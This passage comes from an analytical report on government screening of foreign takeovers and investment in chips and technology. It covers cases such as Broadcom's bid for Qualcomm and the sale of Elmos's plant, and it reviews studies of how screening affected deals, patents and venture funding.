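Germany's inaction does not fully explain why GlobalWafers built a factory in Texas. Hsu had said before the deadline that the company would probably invest in America if the deal failed, and the failure left it with cash. But she also said that GlobalWafers had followed a "dual-track strategy" from the start of the bid, so it had been planning new factories anyway. American subsidies also mattered a great deal. In *GlobalWafers plans US$5bn Texas fab* (Wang, 2022), Hsu called the subsidy law then before Congress "crucial" and said that a long delay would force the company to adjust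 its plans. NIST, the American agency that runs the subsidy programme, lists an award of up to $406 million, of which $380 million is for Sherman.

GlobalWafers could probably afford a large new plant because its purchase of Siltronic failed, and it probably chose the location because of subsidies and American customers. Had the purchase succeeded, GlobalWafers would have had less money. It would also have had less need for new capacity, because Siltronic was already building a €2 billion factory in Singapore.

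Siltronic kept its German plants, so Germany didn't lose a factory to Texas, but it lost a prospective owner with plans to expand, though that owner might have expanded elsewhere. The clearest losers were Siltronic's shareholders. In September 2026 the shares traded at about €79, according to APA's *Wacker Chemie reduziert Siltronic-Anteil weiter* (2026). That month the chemical company Wacker Chemie, Siltronic's largest shareholder at the time of the bid, put another 2.2 million shares up for sale. They were worth about €174 million at that price, compared with the €319 million GlobalWafers would have paid. A long slump in wafer demand explains much of the fall in the share price.

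### Broadcom becomes American

Broadcom, which designs chips for networks and phones, was legally based in Singapore but traded on Nasdaq and ran much of its business from San Jose. Its legal base came from Avago, a Singaporean chipmaker that bought the original Californian Broadcom in 2016 and took its name.

On 2 November 2017 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, stood beside President Trump at the White House and announced that the company would move its legal home to the United States. Four days later Broadcom offered about $130 billion, including debt, for Qualcomm. Qualcomm's board refused, and Broadcom nominated its own candidates for the board so that shareholders could overrule the directors.

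CFIUS normally reviews deals that both sides want, but this time Qualcomm asked for the review. On 4 March 2018 the committee ordered Qualcomm to postpone the shareholder vote by 30 days. In a letter to the companies' lawyers, the Treasury said it expected Broadcom to cut Qualcomm's long-term research to raise short-term profits. Qualcomm was one of the main developers of 5G mobile technology, and the Treasury thought that weakening it would leave Chinese companies, above all Huawei, more room to shape the technology's standards.

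Broadcom sped up its move to the United States so that it would be an American company, outside CFIUS's reach, before the postponed vote. It also promised a $1.5 billion fund to train American engineers. On 12 March the president prohibited the takeover and barred Broadcom's nominees from standing for the board. His order cited only "credible evidence" that Broadcom might take action that threatened national security. The Treasury's fuller explanation concerned Broadcom's plans for Qualcomm's research more than its base in Singapore. An American buyer with the same plans would have posed the same risk, but CFIUS would have had no power to stop it.

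Broadcom completed its move on 4 April, three weeks after the order. The order can't have caused a move that Broadcom had announced four months earlier. Screening in general may well have contributed, because CFIUS was holding up Broadcom's $5.5 billion purchase of the network equipment maker Brocade when Tan went to the White House. The purchase closed two weeks after his visit.

Becoming a US company let Broadcom buy the software companies CA Technologies for $18.9 billion and VMware for $61 billion without clearance from CFIUS. It still needed China's approval for VMware, which it received in November 2023 after a long wait. The United States became the legal home of a company that now designs AI chips for several of the largest technology firms.

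Few blocked buyers could copy Broadcom's move to the United States. Broadcom already had American managers, shareholders and engineers, and Singapore, where it had been based, had no dispute with the US government. Moving a company controlled by a Chinese state fund wouldn't change who controls it, and CFIUS looks at control.

### A second buyer for Elmos's plant

Elmos, a German company that makes chips for cars, wanted to stop manufacturing and concentrate on design. In December 2021 it agreed to sell its Dortmund factory for €85 million to Silex Microsystems, a Swedish company owned by Sai Microelectronics of Beijing. The German government first indicated that it would approve the sale, but the cabinet prohibited it on 9 November 2022. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, said Germany had to look closely at takeovers that involved important infrastructure or might send technology to buyers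 outside the EU.

Elmos's production technology was old, and German critics of the ban argued that China had little to learn from it. Silex had also planned to bring Dortmund its methods for making tiny mechanical parts on silicon, such as sensors, so on this account the ban kept know-how out of Germany. The government's better argument was that a Chinese owner could have decided which carmakers got chips in a shortage.

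In June 2023, less than eight months after the ban, Elmos agreed to sell the plant to Littelfuse, an American maker of electronic components, for about €93 million. The sale closed at the end of 2024, and Littelfuse agreed to keep making chips for Elmos for several years. Elmos got a slightly higher price than in the blocked deal, three years after first finding a buyer, and the factory stayed open.

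As at Newport and Lumileds, an American company replaced the Chinese-backed buyer. A company whose sale is blocked seems able to find an American buyer if it has a working factory and regular customers, at least when chips are in demand. Magnachip, whose sales were falling, found no buyer for the whole company at close to the price of the blocked deal. The factories that found new buyers were the more attractive businesses, so it's hard to say how far a government can count on a replacement.

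### Takeovers that never happened

Other buyers give up earlier than the ones in these cases. In February 2016 Unisplendour, a Chinese company from the same state-backed group as Unigroup, dropped a $3.8 billion investment in the American disk drive maker Western Digital as soon as CFIUS said it would review the deal. Economists have tried to estimate how many other deals screening has deterred.

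The best estimate concerns an earlier American law, the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, which Congress passed after a political row over a Dubai company's purchase of port operations in the United States. The law gave Congress more oversight of CFIUS and strengthened the penalties for breaking mitigation agreements. Reviews became much tougher after that. The share of filings that went on to a full investigation rose from about 2 percent to about 45 percent, and the share that buyers withdrew rose from under 2 percent to an average of 12 percent.

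A study of the law followed American listed companies from 1990 to 2016. About a third of the sample was in 61 industries that CFIUS had described as critical to national security, including chips, telecoms and aerospace. The study compared how often foreigners took over companies in those industries and in others, before and after the law. It counted only purchases of more than half the shares, worth at least $100 million, as takeovers.

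After the law, the yearly chance of a foreign takeover fell by 0.49 percentage points more in the security-related industries than elsewhere. The average company in the sample had a 2.1 percent chance of takeover in any year, so this was a large drop. The sample contains roughly 1,200 companies a year in those industries, which works out at about six missing foreign takeovers a year:

1,200 × 0.0049 ≈ 6.

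The estimate comes to nearly 50 deals from 2009 to 2016. Presidents blocked two deals in that period, one by a Chinese-owned wind farm company and the other a bid for Aixtron. If the estimate is right, deterrence and quiet withdrawals stopped far more deals than formal orders did.

The study's results suggest that the financial crisis, which came at the same time as the new rules, didn't cause the drop in large foreign purchases. The crisis hit American buyers too, but they took over companies in the security-related industries as often as before, relative to other industries. Foreign purchases of stakes worth less than $100 million didn't fall, and the two groups of industries hadn't diverged before the rules took effect. The drop was also about four times as large among companies with many patents as among those with few, and CFIUS would be expected to look hardest at companies with many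 patents. Something other than the law could still explain these results, but it would have to affect only large foreign purchases, and mainly those of research-intensive companies in the listed industries.

The study counts the deals lost in the United States but doesn't trace what the buyers did instead. They might have bought a German company, built a factory or kept their money. The study also leaves out private companies, including startups, and Paine and colleagues argue that restrictions make it harder for startups to raise capital.

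### Chinese buyers after 2016

For China, there are figures for more than one destination. In Goujon and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Clawback*, the American research firm Rhodium Group describes how Chinese investment abroad took off after Beijing loosened its rules in 2014 and peaked at $200 billion in 2016, mostly in takeovers in the United States and Europe. Rhodium's earlier counts, some of them made with the Berlin institute MERICS, show what happened next in the two regions:

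| Completed Chinese direct investment | United States | European Union, including Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $46 billion | €37 billion |
| 2017 | $29 billion | €29 billion |
| 2018 | $5 billion | €17 billion |

Chinese purchases in Europe fell by more than half, so on the whole Chinese buyers bought less rather than moving from America to Europe. Some individual buyers did move. Canyon Bridge, for example, bought Imagination after the US government blocked its bid for Lattice.

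Beijing caused part of the fall. In late 2016, worried about money leaving the country, Chinese regulators began to restrict foreign purchases of property, hotels, cinemas, entertainment businesses and sports clubs. Formal guidelines followed in August 2017. These controls applied whether the target was in Ohio or Bavaria, so a comparison of the two regions gives a rough idea of their effect. If Chinese investment in the United States had fallen only as fast as in Europe, it would have been about $21 billion in 2018 instead of $5 billion:

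$46 billion × (17 ÷ 37) ≈ $21 billion.

The $16 billion gap is an estimate of the effect of causes specific to the United States, which include the trade war that began in 2018 as well as CFIUS. The estimate could be too high, because buyers who switched to Europe raise the European figure and so widen the gap, or too low, because Germany and other European countries were tightening their own screening. Most of the fall came before Congress passed FIRRMA in August 2018, so the law can't explain that part, although CFIUS had already become stricter under the old rules.

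Because China's guidelines continued to encourage investment in foreign high technology, technology deals are a better test of screening than the investment totals. In *Techno-Nationalism and Cross-Border Acquisitions in an Age of Geopolitical Rivalry*, Li, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) studied Chinese acquisitions from 2010 to 2022. They found that Chinese companies announced more takeovers in critical American technology sectors after Beijing launched Made in China 2025, and that FIRRMA then reduced both announcements and completions. The fall in announcements means that buyers were staying away as well as losing cases at CFIUS.

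Li and colleagues also found signs that FIRRMA reduced Chinese technology takeovers in allied countries, but only in innovative ones that depended little on trade with China. Diversion would have increased them. The American law may have led these governments to tighten their own rules, or Chinese buyers may have expected them to. In 2021, for example, Italy stopped a Chinese company from buying LPE, which makes machines similar to Aixtron's. The Dutch toolmaker ASM International bought LPE the next year.

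*Selective Scrutiny* (Howe, 2025), an undergraduate thesis on technology takeovers between 2013 and 2023, found that Chinese companies sharply reduced their American purchases after FIRRMA, while companies from countries that share intelligence with the United States bought as much as before or more. This fits the idea that FIRRMA worked as a selective barrier, but technology takeovers boomed everywhere in 2021, which could have hidden some deterrence among allied buyers. Howe's intelligence groups also leave out Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, home to many of the most likely buyers of chip companies.

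The results for friendly buyers seem to conflict with the study of the 2007 law, which found that foreign takeovers declined overall. But the two laws worked differently. The 2007 law made reviews tougher for everybody, whereas FIRRMA came when China was already the main concern.

Some Chinese investment in the chip industry went elsewhere in Asia. The packaging company Huatian took control of Unisem, a Malaysian competitor, in 2019, and Wise Road bought UTAC of Singapore in 2020, a year before its bid for Magnachip. Chinese companies were already strong in packaging, so these purchases added capacity and foreign customers more than new technology.

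Other Chinese owners built factories. Goujon and Bouchaud observe that as scrutiny grew, Chinese-owned chip companies turned increasingly from takeovers to greenfield investment. They list four such projects:

| Company (Chinese owner) | Project | Date | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia (Wingtech) | Expansion in Manchester, Britain | June 2021 | $350 million |
| Nexperia (Wingtech) | Expansion in Hamburg, Germany | June 2021 | $350 million |
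| Nexperia (Wingtech) | Expansion in Malaysia | December 2021 | $340 million |
| Okmetic (National Silicon Industry Group) | Silicon wafer factory in Finland | May 2022 | $422 million |

The four projects total nearly $1.5 billion. In every case the investor was a European company that Chinese owners had bought before screening tightened, so these projects aren't evidence that a newly blocked buyer can get in by building new facilities instead. Finland got a new silicon wafer factory from Chinese-owned Okmetic four months after Germany let a Taiwanese bid for the German wafer maker Siltronic lapse.

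Governments have since begun targeting assets that Chinese companies already own, which Goujon and Bouchaud call a "clawback". CFIUS reportedly made the gaming company Kunlun sell the dating app Grindr three years after Kunlun gained control of it. Other owners sold without being ordered to. In December 2024 the Chinese drug manufacturer WuXi AppTec agreed to sell its American and British cell and gene therapy plants to an American investment firm while Congress was considering a bill that would have kept the company out of federally funded work.

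Pressure of this kind can still leave a business in Chinese hands. When the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List that month, Apple and other customers cancelled large orders for the phones and laptops it assembled. Wingtech soon agreed to sell the assembly business to Luxshare, another Chinese manufacturer, and Apple came to rely on Luxshare more than before. Wingtech kept Nexperia, the chip company that had originally worried Washington, until the Dutch government intervened the next autumn.

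## Effects on startups and research in the screening country

When foreign buyers stay away, the companies they might have bought lose some of their value, and so do startups that have never had a foreign offer. Founders and investors usually make their money by listing a startup on a stock exchange or selling it to a larger company, rather than from its profits, so the range of likely buyers in five years affects whether anyone funds it now.

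### What a missing bidder costs

In a hypothetical auction, three companies bid for a startup that designs chips. Two are American and would pay up to $100 million and $60 million. The third is foreign and would pay up to $90 million. The price stops rising when only one bidder is left, so the American company with the $100 million limit wins at about $90 million. If everyone knows that the government won't approve the foreign company, the same American company wins at about $60 million. The foreign company doesn't get the startup in either case, but its absence costs the founders and their investors about $30 million.

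Now go back to the day when the founders decide whether to start. They think they have a one-in-five chance of getting as far as a sale, and that the attempt will cost $15 million. Their expected proceeds are

0.2 × $90 million = $18 million with the foreign bidder, and

0.2 × $60 million = $12 million without it.

The startup is worth building only if the foreign company can bid. If the founders think approval has a 50% chance, their expected payoff is $15 million and they just break even. If the government then blocks another takeover in the industry, that could deter them by lowering their estimate of the chance of approval.

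Since FIRRMA, the bidders who have left the US market have mostly been Chinese, while Howe found that buyers from close allies stayed. How much a startup loses therefore depends on how likely a Chinese company would have been to be one of its two highest bidders. This is probably more likely for a display equipment startup than for an office software startup.

*In the name of national security* (Shi and Li, 2023) suggests that screening could also hurt research because managers who don't fear a foreign takeover may spend their research budgets less carefully, so the company gets fewer innovations for the same money. This is more plausible at a large listed company than at a startup, where the founders own much of the business and the investors watch them closely.

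### Patents after a reported block

He, Huang and Jia (2025), in *Shielding or Stifling?*, tested whether startups invent less after CFIUS blocks a deal in their industry. Because startups usually learn of a block from the press, the researchers searched news reports from 2008 to 2017 and found 12 deals that they believed CFIUS or the president had stopped. They treated the first report in each industry as a surprise and counted that industry's startups as affected from the following year.

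The study's sample contains 2,118 young, venture-backed American companies in industries that CFIUS had described as critical. The study compared the affected startups with others of similar age and funding in critical industries that had no reported block. The main measure was the number of patents each startup applied for in a year and later obtained. A startup's "core" field was the patent class in which it had filed the most applications over the previous five years.

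| Startups' patents | Change after a block in their industry |
|---|---|
| All patents | down 18.26% |
| Patents in the core field | down 25.75% |
| Citations per patent in the core field | down 23.13% |
| Patents in fields new to the startup | up 35.92% (weak evidence) |
| Patents in other fields it already knew | no clear change |

The paper's abstract gives 18.13 and 25.79 percent for the two main results, but the regression tables support the figures above. For all patents, the coefficient is −0.2016, which implies a fall of 18.26 percent (e^(−0.2016) ≈ 0.8174). Given the margin of error, the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 5 to 30 percent.

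The average startup in the sample obtained about 2.4 patents a year, 1.5 of them in its core field. Core patents fell by 26 percent, or 0.39 a year, which accounts for nearly all of the total decline of roughly 0.43 a year. Some startups moved into new fields, but other inventors didn't cite their patents there any more than before. The decline in patenting lasted about three years and then faded.

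This is consistent with the auction example, but the timing of the blocks makes the estimate less convincing. Only the first block in each industry counts, so electronics, which includes chips, is treated as affected from 2009 onwards. That date comes from the failed purchase of 3Com, a network equipment maker, by Huawei and the investment firm Bain Capital in 2008. The same deal set the date for machinery, data processing and technical services. The later blocked purchases of Lattice and other chip companies therefore add almost nothing to the result.

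For the industries in the 3Com deal, the data include only one year before the block, and the next year was the worst of the financial crisis. If the crisis hurt electronics startups more than those in the comparison industries, the estimated effect of the CFIUS block would include that difference. The researchers found no earlier divergence between the two groups, but one year of data is too little to show much of a trend.

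The list of deals also has problems. There are 14 affected industries in the text but only ten in the table of deals, and eight of those had their first block between 2008 and 2010. At least two of the 12 deals don't seem to have been stopped by CFIUS. A Russian company bought the messaging service ICQ in 2010, and the sale of the car brand Hummer collapsed because the Chinese buyer couldn't get approval in China.

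Better lists of blocked takeovers would still be short. *A Controlling Interest* (Pandya, 2026) names seven deals that Presidents Trump and Biden stopped or unwound between 2017 and 2025. Only two of them, Lattice and Qualcomm, involved chip companies, and none involved a developer of AI models.

*Technology Diffusion and National Security-Based Restrictions on Inward FDI* finds that American companies that control key technologies are about 81 percent more likely than non-innovative ones to face CFIUS intervention when they seek foreign capital. Blocks therefore tend to occur in industries where invention is already high, and patenting there might have slowed even without them.

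Even if patents did fall, research may have fallen less. Startups file patents partly to impress buyers, so a startup that expects fewer buyers may file less and keep more of its work secret. Patents also miss much AI software, which companies keep secret, as chipmakers do with their manufacturing recipes. The study probably gets the direction of the effect right, but the 18 percent estimate is less certain than its precision suggests.

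### Share prices and spending at listed companies

Blocked chip deals hardly count in the patent study, but they matter much more in *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* (Capkun and Grazioli, 2024). The paper covers 23 cases between 2008 and 2019 in which CFIUS or the president stopped a deal for a listed company. Chinese buyers were involved in 21 of them, and 19 dated from the 2016 election campaign or later. Capkun and Grazioli compared other listed American companies whose businesses resembled the target's with the rest of the market.

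The target's shares fell by about 6 percent in the five days around the news. Shares in similar companies fell by about 3 percent over the first month and by 8 to 10 percent over six months, after allowing for general market movements. Investors apparently thought these companies had become less likely to receive a foreign bid. But much of the later decline may have come from other bad news for the same industries, since investors usually react to news within days and shares in the similar companies fell by less than half a percent in the first three days.

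Companies in the target's industry also invested less. Their annual capital spending, as a share of the value of their property and equipment, fell by 7.6 percentage points, about a fifth of the 37 percent average. Research spending fell by roughly a tenth, though the evidence for that is weaker.

The cuts came from companies that were short of money. Capital spending fell by about 42 percent among the smallest 30 percent of companies, with no detectable change among the largest 30 percent. This fits the idea that blocks make it harder to raise money better than it fits Shi and Li's explanation, because managers at large, rich companies can also grow careless when nobody threatens to take them over.

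Nearly all of the drop in investment comes from 2017 to 2019, and blocks before the 2016 election had no measurable effect. The United States and China were also raising tariffs and restricting each other's companies from 2017 to 2019, which may have caused some of the drop. Capkun and Grazioli argue that tariffs mostly hit other industries, but this only partly answers the objection, since an industry that attracts Chinese buyers is likely to have Chinese customers as well.

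The estimated cut in capital spending also shrinks, to 4.1 percentage points or about 11 percent, when the economists add blocked deals for private companies and single business units. It then barely meets the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. They could identify only 41 of the 68 blocks that CFIUS reported for 2015 to 2019, so the rest are missing from the data.

### Venture funding after FIRRMA

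Paine's 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, *Essays in Venture Capital and Corporate Finance*, examines what happened when CFIUS gained power over small stakes in startups, which studies of blocked takeovers can't show. Paine compared venture funding before and after FIRRMA in the 27 industries on the law's list for compulsory filings, including chip manufacturing, telecoms and biotechnology, with funding in other industries.

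According to a summary by Paine and colleagues, Chinese venture capital firms funded about 39 percent fewer startups in the affected industries, relative to other industries. The total number of startups that received venture money fell by about 10 percent.

The second figure is surprisingly large. Before the law, Chinese investors took part in only about 10 percent of funding rounds in these industries. If they cut back by 39 percent, and every startup they dropped failed to find other money, the total would have fallen by only about 4 percent:

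0.10 × 0.39 ≈ 0.04.

More than half of the decline must therefore have come from investors who weren't Chinese. American funds that had previously invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investments in American startups by about 29 percent relative to their investments abroad, though some of that gap could reflect increased investment abroad. The cuts were largest among funds that had worked most often with Chinese partners.

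Venture funds usually share a funding round, so when one partner leaves, the others have to put in more or find a replacement. Chinese partners had also brought connections to China that American funds couldn't easily supply, and American biotech startups with Chinese investors were 22 percent more likely to register drug trials there than those without. Startups that had taken Chinese money then struggled to raise their next round, especially if a long time had passed since the last one. New investors may have wondered why the existing backers weren't investing again.

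Akcigit and colleagues assume in their model that domestic investors never step in when a startup loses its foreign backer. Paine's figures suggest that the actual outcome was even worse, because some domestic investors left too.

Paine also found that startups that received their first funding after FIRRMA were less innovative on average. Investors probably became more cautious because they expected later rounds to be harder to fill. Losing Chinese money didn't directly cause the drop, because Chinese investors hadn't backed more innovative startups than other investors had. To measure innovation so early in a company's life, Paine analysed the text of startups' websites. This measure is indirect, and a startup in a newly sensitive industry might look less innovative only because it says less about its technology online.

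FIRRMA also came at the start of a trade war. Comparing industries removes the effect of anything that hit all startups equally, but Chinese investors may have lost interest in sensitive industries in particular, for example because export controls made the technology harder to use in China. The law is still the most obvious reason for a 39 percent drop.

### Drug projects on both sides

Paine could follow individual projects in biotechnology because drug candidates pass through recognised stages on the way to approval. After FIRRMA, American startups that had raised Chinese money were more likely to suspend drug projects or license them to other companies. The effect was strongest when a Chinese firm had led the investment, and it was larger for riskier kinds of drug and for startups that had never had a drug approved. Some of these drugs would have failed anyway, but a company that drops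 its riskiest projects first also loses some of its most original ones.

The same records contain the best available sign that screening slowed the spread of technology. Paine compared American and Chinese startups that were working on similar therapies and shared a Chinese investor. Before the law, the Chinese startup tended to be further along when the American one was. Afterwards this link weakened, and the Chinese startups fell further behind the American ones.

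The widening gap between American startups and Chinese companies is what one would expect if the investors had been passing on what they learned in American boardrooms. It is more striking because the American startups were losing projects at the same time, which should have made them easier to catch. But if the startups dropped their weakest projects, the remaining ones would look further ahead even if Chinese companies had not slowed down. The pandemic also disrupted trials soon after FIRRMA took effect. Paine and colleagues accept that none of this proves the law stopped a transfer that would have harmed national security.

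Applying these results to chips and AI is risky. Like biotech startups, chip startups need years of funding before they sell much, so losing an investor could hurt them just as badly. AI startups can often sell their products sooner, and a lost Chinese investor is easier to replace because American funding for AI has been plentiful in recent years.

The evidence on diffusion is even harder to apply to AI and chips. An investor on a drug startup's board can learn which approaches failed, often years before anyone publishes the results. In AI, much of the knowledge spreads through papers, openly available models and engineers who change jobs, and Chinese developers have come within months of the American leaders largely by those means. Chipmaking has more secrets, but chip companies don't register each stage of their progress as drug developers do, which makes Paine's comparison hard to repeat.

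### Missing deals in Europe

European governments extended screening to different sectors at different times, which gives economists more to compare than a single American law does. In *Investment Screening and Venture Capital*, a study for the Kiel Institute, Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna (2025) counted cross-border venture deals by investor country, startup country, sector and quarter.

If Canadian investment in German AI startups falls after Germany begins to screen AI deals, the reason could also be that Canadians are investing less in Germany generally or that investment in AI is falling everywhere. The method controls for both possibilities, and for the usual level of Canadian investment in German AI, and attributes any remaining fall to screening.

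Screened sectors had about 21 percent fewer cross-border deals than they would otherwise have had. The average hides large differences:

- late-stage deals fell by about 37 percent, and early-stage deals showed no clear change
- deals with investors from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by about 59 percent
- deals by purely financial investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, fell by about 19 percent

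Governments in the EU prohibited only around 1 percent of the deals they screened, so most of the missing deals must be ones that investors abandoned or never proposed. Late-stage investors have more reason to worry about screening than early ones. They invest far more per deal, an average of about $47 million before screening compared with less than $4 million for early-stage deals. They also expect to sell soon, so they care more about which buyers the government will accept.

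Governments presumably had good reason to worry about some of the lost deals, particularly those with buyers from outside the OECD. Concern about others is harder to justify. Eichenauer and colleagues mention Playbrush, a Viennese startup that makes electronic toothbrushes for children. It had to go through investment screening when the Japanese company Sunstar bought it in 2021.

The researchers estimate that Europe lost about 2,000 venture deals between 2007 and 2022. There were about 7,200 deals in the screened sectors, and if that is 79 percent of the number there would have been without screening, the full number would have been about 9,100.

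The regressions stop at the end of 2019 because the pandemic disrupted cross-border deals. The number of country-sector combinations subject to screening quadrupled between 2020 and 2022. The estimate of 2,000 therefore applies an effect measured under the older, narrower rules to three years when the rules were much broader, and the true number could be much higher or lower.

Eichenauer and colleagues also couldn't test whether European investors replaced the missing foreign ones, but they doubt it because Europe already had trouble financing its larger startups. If they are right, European screening removes foreign money at the stage where startups have the fewest alternatives.

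### Kateeva and the price of refusing the money

Kateeva, an American maker of display-printing machines, also struggled to raise money to expand. It had early venture funding and support from the US Department of Energy. But by the mid-2010s venture investors preferred software, which needs no factories, and no public programme was designed to fund a young manufacturer's expansion. In 2016 Chinese investors provided the money, including display makers that wanted the printers for their own industry.

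The investors' money kept Kateeva going, but its plans to list in the United States quietly stalled soon afterwards. The round also helped the investors take more control later, and production appeared to move to China.

Under FIRRMA, CFIUS could have reviewed the 2016 round if it gave the investors board seats or access to technical information. Blocking the investment would probably have kept the printing technology from the display makers for some time, but it would also have left Kateeva short of money when its American backers were already unwilling to pay. The company might then have closed, leaving its patents and engineers available to anyone, as Qimonda's were.

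A purely financial stake, with no board seat and no access to designs, might have been safer, but investors who wanted the technology for their own factories would have had little reason to buy one.

Public money could in theory fill such a gap, but Paine and colleagues are sceptical. They cite the economist Josh Lerner's review of government venture programmes, which found dozens or even hundreds of failures for each success. They also describe the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which was supposed to work like a venture fund but struggled to turn prototypes into purchases. A guaranteed order might have helped a company like Kateeva more than a grant, but the American government doesn't buy machines for printing television screens.

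### Benefits that leave no data

The studies can use databases to estimate some of the harm from screening, such as fewer patents, lower share prices and fewer deals, but they can't estimate its main intended benefit. If screening keeps a radar component out of a foreign missile, for example, nobody records it. Anyone who simply adds up the studies' findings will therefore conclude that screening does harm.

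Some evidence suggests that the benefit of screening could be substantial. According to Paine and colleagues, investments by Chinese companies in American startups were followed by two to three times as much learning in the investor's home country as the average foreign corporate investment. Screening also discourages takeover attempts that never become public, and those may include the most worrying ones.

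Some analysts think the American rules are still too weak. ITIF's *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) argues that CFIUS is still designed for the Cold War with the Soviet Union and pays too little attention to technologies with both civilian and military uses. The think tank wants Congress to pass a new version of FIRRMA that is tougher on China.

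Secrecy can also protect bad decisions. If outsiders can't check a national security claim, a company can make one merely because it dislikes foreign competition. Paine and colleagues warn that industries may lobby to be listed as sensitive sectors for the same reason, while global companies with real security problems lobby to stay off the list.
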